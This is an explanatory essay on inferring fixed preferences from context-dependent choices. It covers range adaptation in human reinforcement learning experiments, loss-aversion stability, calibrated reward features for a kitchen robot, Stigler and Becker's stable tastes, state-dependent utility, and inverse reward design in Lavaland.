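Insurance customers can read the premium and the deductible before they choose, but people often learn what an option is worth only by trying it, as with a new route to work. Someone who has learned about some options in one task and others in a second may later have to choose between options from both. A person with a fixed θ should then be able to rank them all, but only if they remember what each one was worth in units that apply to both tasks.

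### Symbols worth cents and symbols worth a euro

Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, tested this with 60 people, who chose between abstract symbols that always came in the same four pairs. In one pair, the better symbol paid €1 three times in four and the worse symbol paid €1 one time in four. A second pair had the same odds but paid 10 cents. In the other two pairs, one with losses of €1 and one with losses of 10 cents, the better symbol lost less often. In all four pairs, the outcome was otherwise zero.

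Nobody told the participants these numbers, so they had to learn from the outcomes. Each pair came up 20 times, mixed in with the others. Twenty participants saw only the outcome of the symbol they chose, while the other 40 also saw the outcome of the symbol they rejected on half of the trials. After two such sessions, each with new symbols, Bavard and colleagues recombined the eight symbols from the last session into all 28 possible pairs and asked which symbol in each pair had the higher value. They showed no outcomes in this test, paid nothing for it, and had not told participants about it in advance.

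People learned to choose the better symbol more often than chance in every kind of pair. Their accuracy was only slightly higher for €1 than for 10 cents (by 10 percentage points in the smaller group and 5 in the larger one).

People chose less well in the test. They picked the better 10-cent symbol in 71 per cent of the pairs that included it and the worse €1 symbol in only 41 per cent, although the 10-cent symbol was worth 7.5 cents on average and the €1 symbol 25. They also preferred the 10-cent symbol when the two were paired with each other. People even tended to prefer a symbol that lost 2.5 cents on average to one that gained 2.5 cents.

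### Storing a reward as a position in its range

Range adaptation would produce these reversals. In its simplest form, the learner converts each outcome to

(reward − minimum) / (maximum − minimum),

where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest outcomes in that pair, and then learns the average of the converted outcomes.

Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri ran a larger experiment in 2021. Two pairs of symbols paid 10 points or nothing, and two paid 1 point or nothing. In each pair, one symbol again paid three times in four and the other one time in four. In the 10-point pairs, range adaptation turns 10 into 1 and leaves 0 as it is, so the learner stores the better symbol, worth 7.5 points on average, as 0.75 and the worse one, worth 2.5, as 0.25. In the 1-point pairs, the range is already 0 to 1, so the symbols worth 0.75 and 0.25 keep those values.

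*Range*, hrl-team's public repository for the experiment's data, lists the new pairs as 7.5 against 0.75, 2.5 against 0.25, 7.5 against 0.25 and 2.5 against 0.75. A learner who adapted completely would be indifferent in the first two, since the stored values are equal. The learner would get 7.5 against 0.25 right, but would treat 2.5 against 0.75 as 0.25 against 0.75 and choose the symbol worth less than a third as much. Without any other errors, this learner would be right half the time, no better than chance.

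The same rescaling is useful as long as the symbols stay in their original pairs. Suppose a learner knows the true averages and chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. The learner picks the better symbol 99 times in 100 when the gap is 5 points, but only 62 times in 100 when it is 0.5 points. Range adaptation makes both gaps 0.5, so the learner does equally well in both pairs at any β. For the 10-point pairs, this is equivalent to dividing β by ten, which is also what the courier needed when the currency changed. Because rewards in the two kinds of pair are exactly proportional and the better symbol is the same in both, forgetting the scale does the learner no harm until symbols from different pairs are offered together.

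Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, reanalysed the 2021 data from 800 people in eight versions of the task. During learning, people chose the better symbol 69 per cent of the time on average (71 per cent in the 10-point pairs and 67 per cent in the 1-point pairs). With the recombined pairs, they chose the better symbol 62 per cent of the time. When a symbol worth 2.5 points was paired with one worth 0.75, they chose the 2.5-point symbol only 42 per cent of the time.

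### Adapting halfway

An accuracy of 62 per cent is too high for complete range adaptation, and 42 per cent on the critical pair is too low for someone who stores points as points. Bavard and colleagues had met the same problem in 2018, and fitted a model that stores a mixture:

stored reward = ω × (rescaled reward) + (1 − ω) × (actual reward).

A person with ω = 0 stores the actual amounts, and a person with ω = 1 adapts completely. The average estimate was 0.50.

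Adapting halfway is more than enough to reverse a choice. The worse €1 symbol is worth 0.25 whether or not the learner rescales it. The better 10-cent symbol is worth 0.075 in euros and 0.75 after rescaling, so its stored value is 0.075 + 0.675ω, which exceeds 0.25 when ω is above 0.26. At the average ω of 0.50, its stored value is 0.41, well above 0.25, so the learner prefers the 10-cent symbol.

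The rescaling developed over time. A model that stored actual amounts predicted people's choices better than one that adapted completely in the first half of a session, but worse in the second half. Rescaling was also stronger in people who had noticed that the symbols came in fixed pairs. People with a higher ω chose better in the 10-cent pairs and worse in the final test, where differences in ω accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Part of this link is automatic, because ω was estimated from people's choices. An observer who picked out the most successful learners of small rewards would still tend to pick people who later misjudged the recombined pairs.

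### Other ways to arrive at the same choices

Range adaptation is one of several formulas that fit these results. The most popular alternative among neuroscientists, divisive normalisation, divides each reward by the sum of all the rewards on offer. With two symbols and a lowest reward of zero, the two formulas make almost the same predictions. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (Bavard and Palminteri, 2023) separated them by varying the number of symbols as well as the range. Here is the value each formula would give a symbol worth 50 points, depending on the symbols people learned it with.

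| Learned alongside | Range adaptation | Divisive normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 14 and 32 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 14 and 86 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

Across experiments with 500 people in all, Bavard and Palminteri found that the best symbols learned in groups of three did as well as those learned in pairs, or slightly better if anything. If people valued symbols by dividing each reward by the sum of the rewards in its group, the best symbols from groups of three should have lost much of their appeal.

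Range adaptation mispredicted how people would value the middle symbols. It placed a symbol worth 50 halfway between symbols worth 14 and 86, but people treated it as barely better than the worst one. Bavard and Palminteri could fit this by raising the rescaled reward to a power of about 3 on average, which turns 0.5 into 0.13. They then ran versions in which the best symbol was sometimes visible but unavailable, so people often had to choose the middle one, and people came to value the middle symbol more. The power can't explain this change because it applies to every outcome alike. Bavard and Palminteri suggest that people pay more attention to outcomes they have chosen.

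Molinaro and Collins explain the neglect of middle symbols more simply, by proposing that people reward themselves for picking the best option available. Their model learner stores a mixture of the actual reward and an all-or-nothing internal reward. Choosing a middle symbol usually brings no internal reward because a better option was available.

To test this against range adaptation, they taught 50 people about two groups of three symbols. The symbols in each group were worth 14, 50 and 86. Sometimes only two symbols from a group were on offer. One group's middle symbol was often offered with only the symbol worth 14, which made it the better choice, while the other group's was often offered with only the symbol worth 86. Range adaptation over the whole group gives both middle symbols a value of (50 − 14)/(86 − 14) = 0.5. But when people chose between the two, they picked the one that had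 been paired with the 14 in 76 per cent of cases. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average rating was 56 for that symbol and 39 for the other.

Range adaptation also predicts the preference if people treat each pair as a separate context, because the symbol worth 50 then has a rescaled value of 1 beside the symbol worth 14 and 0 beside the one worth 86. Molinaro and Collins therefore ran a version in which the unavailable symbol and its outcome stayed on the screen, to encourage people to see all three symbols as one group, and got the same result. Their model also did better than range adaptation on the 2021 data, but slightly worse on the 2018 data.

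*Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (2025) proposes a third possibility, that people are drawn to whatever they have chosen often. It reanalyses six earlier data sets, including those from 2018 and from the experiments with the unavailable best symbol. Repetition is a serious alternative explanation because the designs confound it with value. By the end of learning, people have chosen the better 1-point symbol many times and the worse 10-point symbol rarely. The same is true of Molinaro and Collins's two middle symbols, so their experiment can't separate the effect of a reward for reaching the goal from that of a habit of choosing. The ratings are some evidence against habit as the full explanation, since a habit of picking a symbol needn't make anyone believe that it pays more. But people might infer from their own past choices that a symbol was good.

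### What people want and what they remember

The choice of 0.75 over 2.5 could reflect a fixed, ordinary preference. The symbol worth 2.5 pays 10 points one time in four, while the symbol worth 0.75 pays 1 point three times in four, so a cautious person might well prefer the smaller, more likely prize. With a power utility, anyone whose relative risk aversion is above 0.52 would prefer it. Several of the averages Holzmeister and Stefan measured in Innsbruck were higher than that.

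Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2023), in *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, checked this with 561 people in 11 countries. (WEIRD is psychologists' shorthand for the Western, educated societies that most of their participants come from.) The participants learned about the same symbols as in the 2021 experiment and chose between them in new pairs. They then made the same choices again with the prizes and probabilities written out. The table shows how often participants chose the option with the higher average.

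| Choice | Values stored under complete range adaptation | Learned by trial and error | Written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 or 0.25 | 0.75 or 0.25 | 70 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 7.5 or 0.75 | 0.75 or 0.75 | 56 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 2.5 or 0.75 | 0.25 or 0.75 | 33 per cent | 60 per cent |

Caution explains part of the last row, since people chose the option with the smaller average four times in ten even when they could see the numbers. It can't explain why choices of the larger average fell from 60 to 33 per cent without the numbers. Nor can it explain the middle row, where both options pay out three times in four and one pays ten times as much. Anyone who wants more points should take that one, whatever their attitude to risk. People nearly always did when they could read the prizes, but they chose almost at random when they had to rely on what they had learned. They had not learned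 carelessly, since they had picked the better symbol about 80 per cent of the time in both the 10-point and the 1-point pairs.

A change in preferences between the pairs would not by itself explain why people chose 0.75 over 7.5. If a point had mattered ten times as much to them in the 1-point pairs, that would fit the learning phase perfectly. But if they remembered the symbols in points, whatever weight they gave a point during the test would apply to both symbols, and they would choose 7.5. They must have remembered something other than points, or some habit must have overridden what they remembered.

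Other evidence suggests that the distortion is in the stored values. When Bavard and Palminteri asked people to rate each symbol, the ratings almost perfectly predicted how often people would choose it (a rank correlation of 0.99). The distortion therefore affects what people believe about the symbols as well as how they choose. In the 2018 data, a model that stored accurate values and rescaled them only at the moment of choice fitted worse and could not produce the reversals.

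These stored values are biased as well as imprecise. Noise alone would move people's choices towards 50 per cent, so a figure of 33 per cent means that they were wrong in a consistent direction. More information should also reduce noise, yet people in the 2021 experiment who saw the outcomes of both symbols relied more on the internal reward, by Molinaro and Collins's estimates, than people who saw only one. It seems that people remembered well how each symbol did against its partner, but remembered poorly how much it paid. That was reasonable, since nobody in the 2018 experiment knew that the pairs would be broken up. The experiment doesn't show what people would remember if they expected to need the amounts.

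In Molinaro and Collins's account, people enjoy picking the best option, so they care about something besides points. An observer could add this preference as a feature with a constant weight, as with the driver's minutes of lateness, but it would not explain the errors in the final test. The best option there is the one worth more, so a person who cared about both points and success would have two reasons to choose 7.5 over 0.75. People choose 0.75 because the stored value of a symbol includes past successes against the option it used to be paired with.

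An observer who took these choices at face value would conclude that people prefer fewer points. Writing out the options partly helps because people no longer have to remember them, but it also changes the kind of decision. According to a project summary from ANR, the French research agency, Garcia and colleagues (2023) found that people who choose between a learned option and a described one give too little weight to the learned value. The observer would then have to account for how a person found out about each option as well as what it pays.

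### Loss aversion and the surrounding gambles

Context can also affect choices between described options, where memory matters less. Many people are loss averse, meaning they give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Someone who counts losses double will refuse an even chance of winning €15 or losing €10, because the loss counts as €20. Researchers usually treat this weight as a stable part of a person's preferences, so it is a natural candidate for θ.

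Walasek and Stewart reported in 2015 that loss aversion could disappear or reverse depending on the other gambles in the experiment. The logic resembles range adaptation. If gains run up to €40 and losses up to €20, then a loss of €10 is halfway up its range, while a gain of €10 is only a quarter of the way up, so the loss looks bigger. Swapping the two ranges makes the gain look bigger. But they used different people for each set of gambles, so they couldn't tell whether the people who were most loss averse with one set would also be the most loss averse with another.

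*Absolute and relative stability of loss aversion across contexts* (Spektor, Kellen and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments in which the same people chose from one set of gambles designed to encourage gain seeking and another designed to encourage loss aversion. The set affected their choices, though not consistently. In one experiment, people took the riskier gamble 62 per cent of the time in the gain-seeking set and 55 per cent in the loss-aversion set. The order of the sets also mattered. People who started with the gain-seeking set took the riskier gamble 68 per cent of the time there, and still took it 66 per cent of the time in the loss-aversion set.

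Individual differences in loss aversion were more stable than its overall level. Spektor and colleagues write in their abstract that estimates of a person's loss aversion have "a considerable degree of stability" across contexts. Einav and colleagues looked for the same kind of consistency among the Alcoa employees, and it seems to be stronger here.

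## A kitchen robot and a hot stove: fixed weights, changing features

When a person's choices shift with the surroundings, an observer can either let θ differ between contexts or keep θ fixed and let the context change the features. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues took the second approach with a robot arm that carries things around a kitchen. The arm may pass straight over a cold stove, but it should keep some distance as the stove warms up and stay well away when it is on high. In their account, the person always cares equally about safety, and heat changes how much distance matters for safety. An observer who measured only the distance to the stove would think that the person's weight on distance kept changing. Range adaptation distorted what people remembered, but here people could know all the facts and still want the robot to move differently when the stove is hot.

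### Distance that matters only when the stove is hot

The model starts with ordinary base features such as distance from the stove, each scaled from 0 to 1. A "calibrated feature" φ′ takes a base feature and the whole state, including the heat, and returns a new number between 0 and 1. In its linear form, the reward is then

reward(s) = θ₁φ′₁(s) + θ₂φ′₂(s) + …,

with the same θ in every context.

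For their simulated users, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues wrote the calibrated stove feature as a formula. Let d be the distance from the stove and h its heat, both between 0 and 1. If the stove is off, the feature is 1 at any distance. If it is on, the feature is

(1 + d)² + 2(1 − h)² − 3,

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1.

This example adds a speed feature, which heat doesn't affect, to show how a fixed θ can produce different routes. The person gives the stove feature a weight of 1 and speed a weight of 0.5. The direct route passes the stove at a distance of 0.5 and a speed of 1. The detour stays at a distance of 1 and has a speed of 0.2. The table gives each route's score at its closest point to the stove.

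| Heat | Stove feature, direct | Stove feature, detour | Reward, direct | Reward, detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 1 | 1.37 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.73 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The person prefers the direct route until the heat reaches about 0.18, and the detour from then on. No single weight on raw distance could produce this switch. The detour always adds 0.5 to the distance and lowers speed by 0.4, so the weight would have to be below 0.8 in a cool kitchen and above 0.8 in a hot one.

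Someone in more of a hurry might give speed a weight of 1.5. The detour would then lose 1.2 and gain at most 1, so this person would want the direct route however hot the stove is. The same stove feature works for both people, as long as they agree on how heat changes the safe distance. A robot that has learned the feature only needs to learn the weights for each new task.

### Teaching one feature at a time

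To learn a calibrated feature, such as distance from the laptop, the robot shows a person two states and asks in which one it respects that feature better. The person considers only that feature. If the robot is holding a full mug near the laptop in one state and an empty mug there in the other, the person picks the state with the empty mug. The person can also answer that the states are equal, for example when the feature is distance from the stove and the stove is off in both.

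A small neural network represents each calibrated feature. Its inputs are the base feature and the full state, which was a list of 23 numbers in the simulations, with no indication of which numbers matter. Training models the person's choice between the two states with the Boltzmann formula, using β = 1 and φ′ in place of the expected reward, and adjusts the network to make the person's answers as likely as possible. An answer of "equal" moves the two states' φ′ values closer together, and it gets ten times the weight of other answers because it shows where context makes no difference.

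The robot then keeps the learned features fixed and asks the person which of two states they prefer overall. It learns the weights θ from these answers, using the same formula with the reward in place of φ′. The person still has to name the base features in advance, so the method does not help with a feature nobody thought to include.

### How the robot did with simulated users

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method in three simulated kitchens, each with a stove whose heat varied. The robot carried a block of varying weight in one, a cup of varying fullness in another, and a utensil of varying sharpness in the third. Each kitchen had three features, such as the distance to the stove or the angle of the cup.

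They compared the method with multi-task learning, in which a network learns one shared representation from several different preferences, in the hope that it will also capture the effects of context. They trained versions on 1, 10, 25 and 50 preferences. All the methods received the same number of questions in the first stage, 100 when context affected one feature and 300 when it affected all three. The table shows how often each method ordered two new states correctly after five answers about a new set of weights. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

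| What the robot carried | Features affected by context | Calibrated features | Best multi-task version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | stove distance | 80 per cent | 65 per cent |
| Cup | stove distance | 75 per cent | 65 per cent |
| Utensil | stove distance | 86 per cent | 73 per cent |
| Block | all three | 81 per cent | 74 per cent |
| Cup | all three | 81 per cent | 71 per cent |
| Utensil | all three | 79 per cent | 75 per cent |

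The largest gain with five or ten answers was 15 percentage points. The gains were usually smaller when context affected all three features. When it affected only one, the researchers specified which one, so their method could use all 100 questions on that feature, while the multi-task versions had to infer which feature it was from general preferences.

According to the abstract, the method needs a tenth as many preference questions as the multi-task versions to reach the same accuracy. That saving applies only to the second stage. If both methods used 100 questions in the first stage, and this method then needed 5 per task while a multi-task version needed 50, the totals would be 105 and 150 for one task, and 150 and 600 for ten. The method therefore saves the most when a robot reuses its features for many tasks.

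The learned features also failed in some contexts, including the cold-stove case that motivates the method. The simulation drew the stove's heat at random from a continuous range, so the stove was almost never completely off, and the learned feature still treated distance as important when the stove was off.

Every simulated user in these experiments had a constant θ and a reward linear in the calibrated features, as the method assumes. The results show that a robot can exploit this structure where it exists, but they can't show that people's weights are fixed.

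### Twelve people and a hot stove

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues recruited 12 participants to find out whether real people can answer questions about a single feature. Each participant answered 100 questions about how the heat of the stove should affect the robot's distance from it, and 100 about how the sharpness of a utensil should affect its distance from a person. The participants then inspected the unadjusted base feature and what the robot had learned from their first 25 answers, their first 50 and all 100, without knowing which was which.

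On a scale from 4 to 28, participants rated the base feature 12.3 on average for how well it matched their wishes. The average rose to 19.4 after 25 answers, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100. Fifty questions, which took participants roughly five minutes, seem to be about enough for one feature.

Participants varied in what they wanted. Seven of the 12 said in general terms that the robot should stay farther from a hotter stove, but the other five each described something different. One wanted the robot to stay at least half the countertop's width away if the stove was on at all. Another wanted more distance with more heat, except when the robot was holding a spatula. For sharp utensils, six participants shared a general rule and the other six described five variations. One participant's learned feature kept the robot from passing directly over the stove even when the stove was off.

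A calibrated feature therefore depends on both the stove and the person. Someone who wants the robot to keep far from a cold stove may know that the stove can't hurt anything. This method puts that attitude into φ′ and leaves θ unchanged, so the features can include some of what the person values even when θ is constant.

### Music, heroin and stable tastes

The economists Stigler and Becker used a similar strategy in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They proposed that tastes are stable over time and much the same in everyone, and argued that differences in behaviour come from differences in prices, incomes, skills and circumstances. In their model, people use market goods, time and skill to produce what they ultimately want, such as music appreciation or social distinction. Distance from a stove is like one of these inputs, because the amount of safety it produces depends on how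 hot the stove is.

Stigler and Becker's most convincing example is music. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. They replied that listening builds skill, and that a skilled listener gets more appreciation out of an hour. Because the same appreciation then takes less time, people consume more of it without any change in taste.

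This implies, as a simple change in taste would not, that people whose listening grows with experience should also cut back sharply when music becomes more expensive. Suppose a beginner gets one unit of appreciation from an hour and listens for two hours a week. With experience, an hour yields two units, so each unit takes half as much time. If the listener now wants five units, listening time rises to two and a half hours, but if the listener wants only three, it falls to one and a half. Listening time therefore grows only in people whose demand responds strongly to how hard appreciation is to obtain, and a higher price for music makes it harder.

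Heroin has the opposite effect, because past use reduces the euphoria from each dose. Suppose a user at first gets ten units of euphoria from ten doses, but later needs two doses per unit. If the user then settles for eight units, that takes 16 doses, so heroin use rises while euphoria falls. This happens only if demand responds weakly to the price, and Stigler and Becker infer that a tax would do little to reduce addicts' consumption. But addicts would probably also be insensitive to the price if heroin strengthened their taste for it, so this prediction is a weaker test than the one about music.

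Stigler and Becker claim much more than the robot requires. Its designers assume only that each person's weights are stable, and they let weights and features differ between people.

### Renaming a change in preferences

The obvious worry about both approaches is that they make a fixed θ true by definition. In the robot's case, a line of algebra is enough to show the problem. Suppose the person's weight on distance really does change with heat, as θ(h). Then

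θ(h)·d = θ·[θ(h)·d / θ]

for any constant θ other than 0. The expression in brackets is a context-dependent feature with a fixed weight. "The person cares more about distance when the stove is hot" and "distance does more for safety when the stove is hot" therefore predict exactly the same choices, whatever θ(h) is.

Critics have made the same complaint about economics. Hodgson (2012) argues in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory* that utility maximisation can't be falsified because it can be adapted to fit any behaviour, even that of non-human organisms. Stigler and Becker call their own hypothesis "trivial" in one respect, since it only amounts to applying standard economic logic as widely as possible, but they insist that it yields predictions.

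Pollak (2002), in *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics*, considers it "mere semantics" whether we attribute differences in behaviour to unobserved differences in tastes or in what people can produce, if the aim is only to explain the behaviour. But he points out that the choice can matter for judging whether a policy makes people better off. Suppose free lessons lead someone to go to more concerts. If the lessons improved a skill, the person gets more of something they already wanted. If the lessons changed the person's tastes, it is less clear that they gained, because the answer may depend on whether we judge by their old tastes or their new ones. Pollak also notes that Becker later rejected stable preferences and modelled how preferences form and change.

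We can test whether a preference is fixed once we settle how to describe the options. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, give the example of someone who chooses the apple when offered an apple, a banana and a coconut, but chooses the banana when offered only the apple and the banana. No fixed ranking of the three fruits fits both choices. A fixed ranking does fit if we count "an apple when there is a coconut" and "an apple when there is no coconut" as different options, but redescribing the options in this way would make a fixed ranking fit any other pair of choices too.

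Some redescriptions are legitimate, though. Dietrich and List also discuss a dinner guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. This guest has no fixed ranking of slices by size, but "the largest slice on the plate" is a natural property for a polite person to care about. In their framework, a person has a fixed preference over bundles of properties, and the context can affect which properties the person considers or supply some of those properties itself.

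### Caring more or thinking it more likely

Preferences are also harder to infer when the person is unsure about the context. If the light that shows whether the stove is hot is broken, someone who wants the direct route may care little about a hot stove or may think this one is probably cold. We can't tell which from the choice alone, as with the driver who speeds past the school.

Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, because an outcome's value depends on the state of the world in which it occurs. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, illustrates it with a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover within a year. Money is worth more to her if he recovers, because they can enjoy it together. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. Buying it would leave her $10,000 worse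 off if he recovers and $90,000 better off if he doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, her indifference implies that she thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of staying paralysed. If a dollar is worth six times as much to her when he recovers, it implies that she puts that chance at 40 per cent.

Watching her make more bets of this kind doesn't help. An observer can lower the probability of one outcome, raise the probability of the other, and rescale the utilities in each so that the expected utility of every bet stays the same. The usual solution is to assume that utility doesn't depend on the state, which is false when a feature is context-dependent. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory relies on this assumption, admitted that the problem was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

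Tsakas's way out is to add a question whose answer doesn't matter to her once she knows how her husband is. Suppose he joins a trial with a 50 per cent chance of receiving a new drug, and otherwise gets a placebo. Given that he recovers, she doesn't care which he received, so her bets on the drug in that case reveal what she believes. The same is true if he stays paralysed. Say her bets imply a 60 per cent chance that he had the drug if he recovers and a 20 per cent chance if he doesn't. The overall chance of recovery x must then satisfy

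0.6x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.5,

which makes x 75 per cent. Her chance of recovery given the placebo is 0.75 × 0.4 / 0.5, or 60 per cent. She therefore puts the chance that he stays paralysed without the drug at 40 per cent, and the insurance choice shows that money is worth six times as much to her if he recovers. The method still needs an assumption, that she doesn't care about the treatment itself, but this is easier to defend than the assumption that she doesn't care whether he recovers.

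Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, argues that the problem is less general than decision theorists had thought, because it affects other models of choice less than it affects expected utility. The problem didn't arise for the 12 people teaching the robot, who could see how hot the stove was and which utensil the robot was holding.

### Predicting choices in a hotter kitchen

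The assumption that θ is fixed can be tested if an observer can use weights learned in some contexts to predict choices in others. Suppose the observer already knows the stove feature and sets the weight on speed at 0.5 to fix the scale. In each kitchen, the detour reduces the reward from speed by 0.4. At a heat of 0.1, the detour would add 0.13 to the stove feature, and the person takes the direct route, so the weight on the stove is below about 3.1. At a heat of 0.3, the detour adds 0.77 and the person takes it, so the weight is above 0.52. At full heat, the detour adds 1 to the stove feature, which is worth at least 0.52 and outweighs the 0.4 lost from speed. The observer can therefore predict the detour in a kitchen hotter than any in the data. If the person goes straight past the stove instead, no constant weight fits all three choices.

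An observer who allowed a separate weight at every temperature could not predict the person's choice in the hot kitchen, just as with the driver's third road. Neither could someone who recorded only how the person had ranked earlier routes. Dietrich and List point out that a ranking of options gives no information about an option it doesn't include, whereas properties can appear in new combinations. What a person has shown separately about their preferences for speed and stove heat is therefore evidence of how they would rank a route that combines the two in a new way.

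If the prediction failed, the observer could still treat the weight as constant by changing the stove feature. The questions about single features make this harder, because the person's answers constrain the feature independently of their choices between routes. However, these comparisons only show which of two states respects a feature better. They don't directly show how much better, which the predictions depend on. Robots that learn from demonstrations also need extra evidence of this kind, since they may have to infer the features and the weights together. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) sets up this joint problem with a user who provides both demonstrations and language.

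Participants in the study by Forsey-Smerek and colleagues taught the robot features but never chose between whole situations, so their answers don't show whether real people's weights stay fixed as a kitchen heats up. To test this directly, researchers could have people teach the robot the stove feature over the full range of heat and then choose between routes in cool kitchens only. The robot would learn the weights from those choices and predict the same people's choices in hot kitchens. If the predictions failed, the researchers could repeat the questions about the stove feature. Different answers would suggest that the feature had changed, while the same answers would make a change in the weights more likely.

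## Situations the earlier tasks did not contain

In the hot kitchen, the observer already knew that the stove mattered and how heat changed the safe distance. An observer has less evidence when a task contains something that no earlier task did. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects only lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward that covers the target, dirt and grass. Then the robot comes across lava. Nothing in the reward penalises lava, so a robot that maximises the reward may drive straight in.

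Alice's preferences haven't changed. She would have wanted the robot to avoid lava all along, but she never thought to write that down. The mistake was to treat the numbers she wrote as her θ.

### What a written reward reveals

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that θ is fixed and treat the written reward as evidence about it, much as inverse reinforcement learning treats behaviour. Designers usually test a reward in the environments they have in mind and adjust it until the robot does what they want. The written reward is therefore likely to produce good behaviour in those environments, but it may produce any behaviour in others.

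Write θ̃ for the written reward, and let φ̃ list how much of each feature the robot can expect to collect when it follows θ̃ in the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer whose true parameters are θ writes θ̃ with a probability proportional to exp(β θ·φ̃), where β now measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution over the true parameters:

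P(θ | θ̃) ∝ P(θ) · exp(β θ·φ̃) / Z(θ).

P(θ) is how likely the robot considered θ beforehand. Z(θ) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written. Without Z(θ), the robot would favour any θ that gives everything a high score.

Suppose the robot can cut across a lawn or go round it in training, and Alice's written reward sends it round. If she dislikes grass, going round is better by 2. If she doesn't mind grass, cutting across is better by 1. With β = 1 and a choice between two rewards, one for each route, the probability that she writes the one for going round is 0.88 if she dislikes grass and 0.27 if she doesn't. If the robot initially considered it equally likely that she dislikes grass or doesn't mind it, it should now be 77 per cent sure that she dislikes it.

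Suppose also that Alice's true weight on lava could be −10, 0 or 10, and that the robot initially considered these equally likely. There was no lava in training, so all three weights give the same behaviour there. The 0 that Alice in effect wrote is therefore no evidence that she meant 0, and each weight keeps its probability of one third.

To make this inference, the robot must know which rewards the designer had to choose from and how it would behave under each, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains. It must also know where the designer tested them. If Alice had tried her reward on a map with lava and left the weight at 0, that would be real evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

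### Planning for the worst case

A robot that is uncertain about the weight on lava must still choose a route. Suppose that, before counting the lava itself, crossing one square of it gives 2 more reward than a detour. Under the three possible weights, the total difference is −8, 2 or 12. The average is 2, so a robot that maximises expected reward would cross. Averaging over θ always gives the same plan as using the average θ. Here the average weight on lava is 0, which is the weight Alice wrote.

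Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample possible values of θ and choose the path with the best worst-case reward across those values. Crossing could bring a penalty of 8, so the robot takes the detour.

This kind of caution depends on what the robot compares its options with. Suppose option A is better than option B by 3 under one possible θ and worse by 1 under another. If B counts as zero, the worst case for A is −1 and the robot picks B. If A counts as zero, the worst case for B is −3 and the robot picks A. Adding a constant to every reward would not affect a robot that maximises expected reward, but adding a different constant under each θ can reverse a cautious robot's choice. The mix of features that the robot typically met in training worked best of the reference points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, and it makes the cautious robot prefer familiar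 options.

The tests used small simulated grid worlds called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of each test map was lava. When the robot could detect each type of terrain directly, it reliably avoided the lava. It also did well in a version with two sets of sensors that had always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava looked like grass to one set and like the target to the other. The cautious robot could not tell which set Alice's reward should have relied on, so it went to a target that both recognised.

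In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers for each square, with typical values that depended on the terrain. It still avoided lava when Alice's reward used those numbers directly, because rewards that gave lava a low score fitted the training maps as well as rewards that gave it a high one. Every method did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, since the classifier was quite likely to label at least one lava square as the target.

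The designers' θ was assumed to be fixed here, as it was for the kitchen robot's simulated users, so the results don't test whether real people's θ is fixed.

The method also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. If the robot has never seen gold, the worst case for gold is as bad as the worst case for lava, so the robot will avoid both. They expect robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

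Caution also doesn't help if the true θ isn't among the possibilities the robot considers. Hadfield-Menell's later thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), shows that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about can keep making mistakes indefinitely, no matter how many orders the person gives it.

### A separate reward for each environment

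If a written reward is evidence only about the environment it was written for, designers don't need to write one that works everywhere. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, had people write a separate reward for each environment. Their method then multiplies together the evidence from each environment to look for a single θ under which all the behaviour those rewards produce is good.

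A single true weight can explain a robot's paths in two rooms even if the designer wrote a different number for each. Suppose the designer gives a vase a weight of 10 in one room, where any weight above 2 would produce the same path, and a weight of 1 in another, where any weight below 5 would produce the same path. A true weight between 2 and 5 explains both paths. Averaging the two numbers would give 5.5, which is above 5 and so sends the robot the wrong way in the second room.

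Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people who adjusted rewards for a grid world and 60 who did so for a robot arm moving around a person, a vase and a table. Participants moved sliders until the robot's path matched one shown on the screen. They did this once for each environment separately and once with a single set of weights for all of them. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4 per cent less time on average than writing a joint one. In environments not used for the design, the reward combined from the separate ones also lost 69.8 per cent less of the attainable reward. Treating the joint reward as evidence, as Alice's robot does, improved its results, but they were still worse than those of the combined reward.

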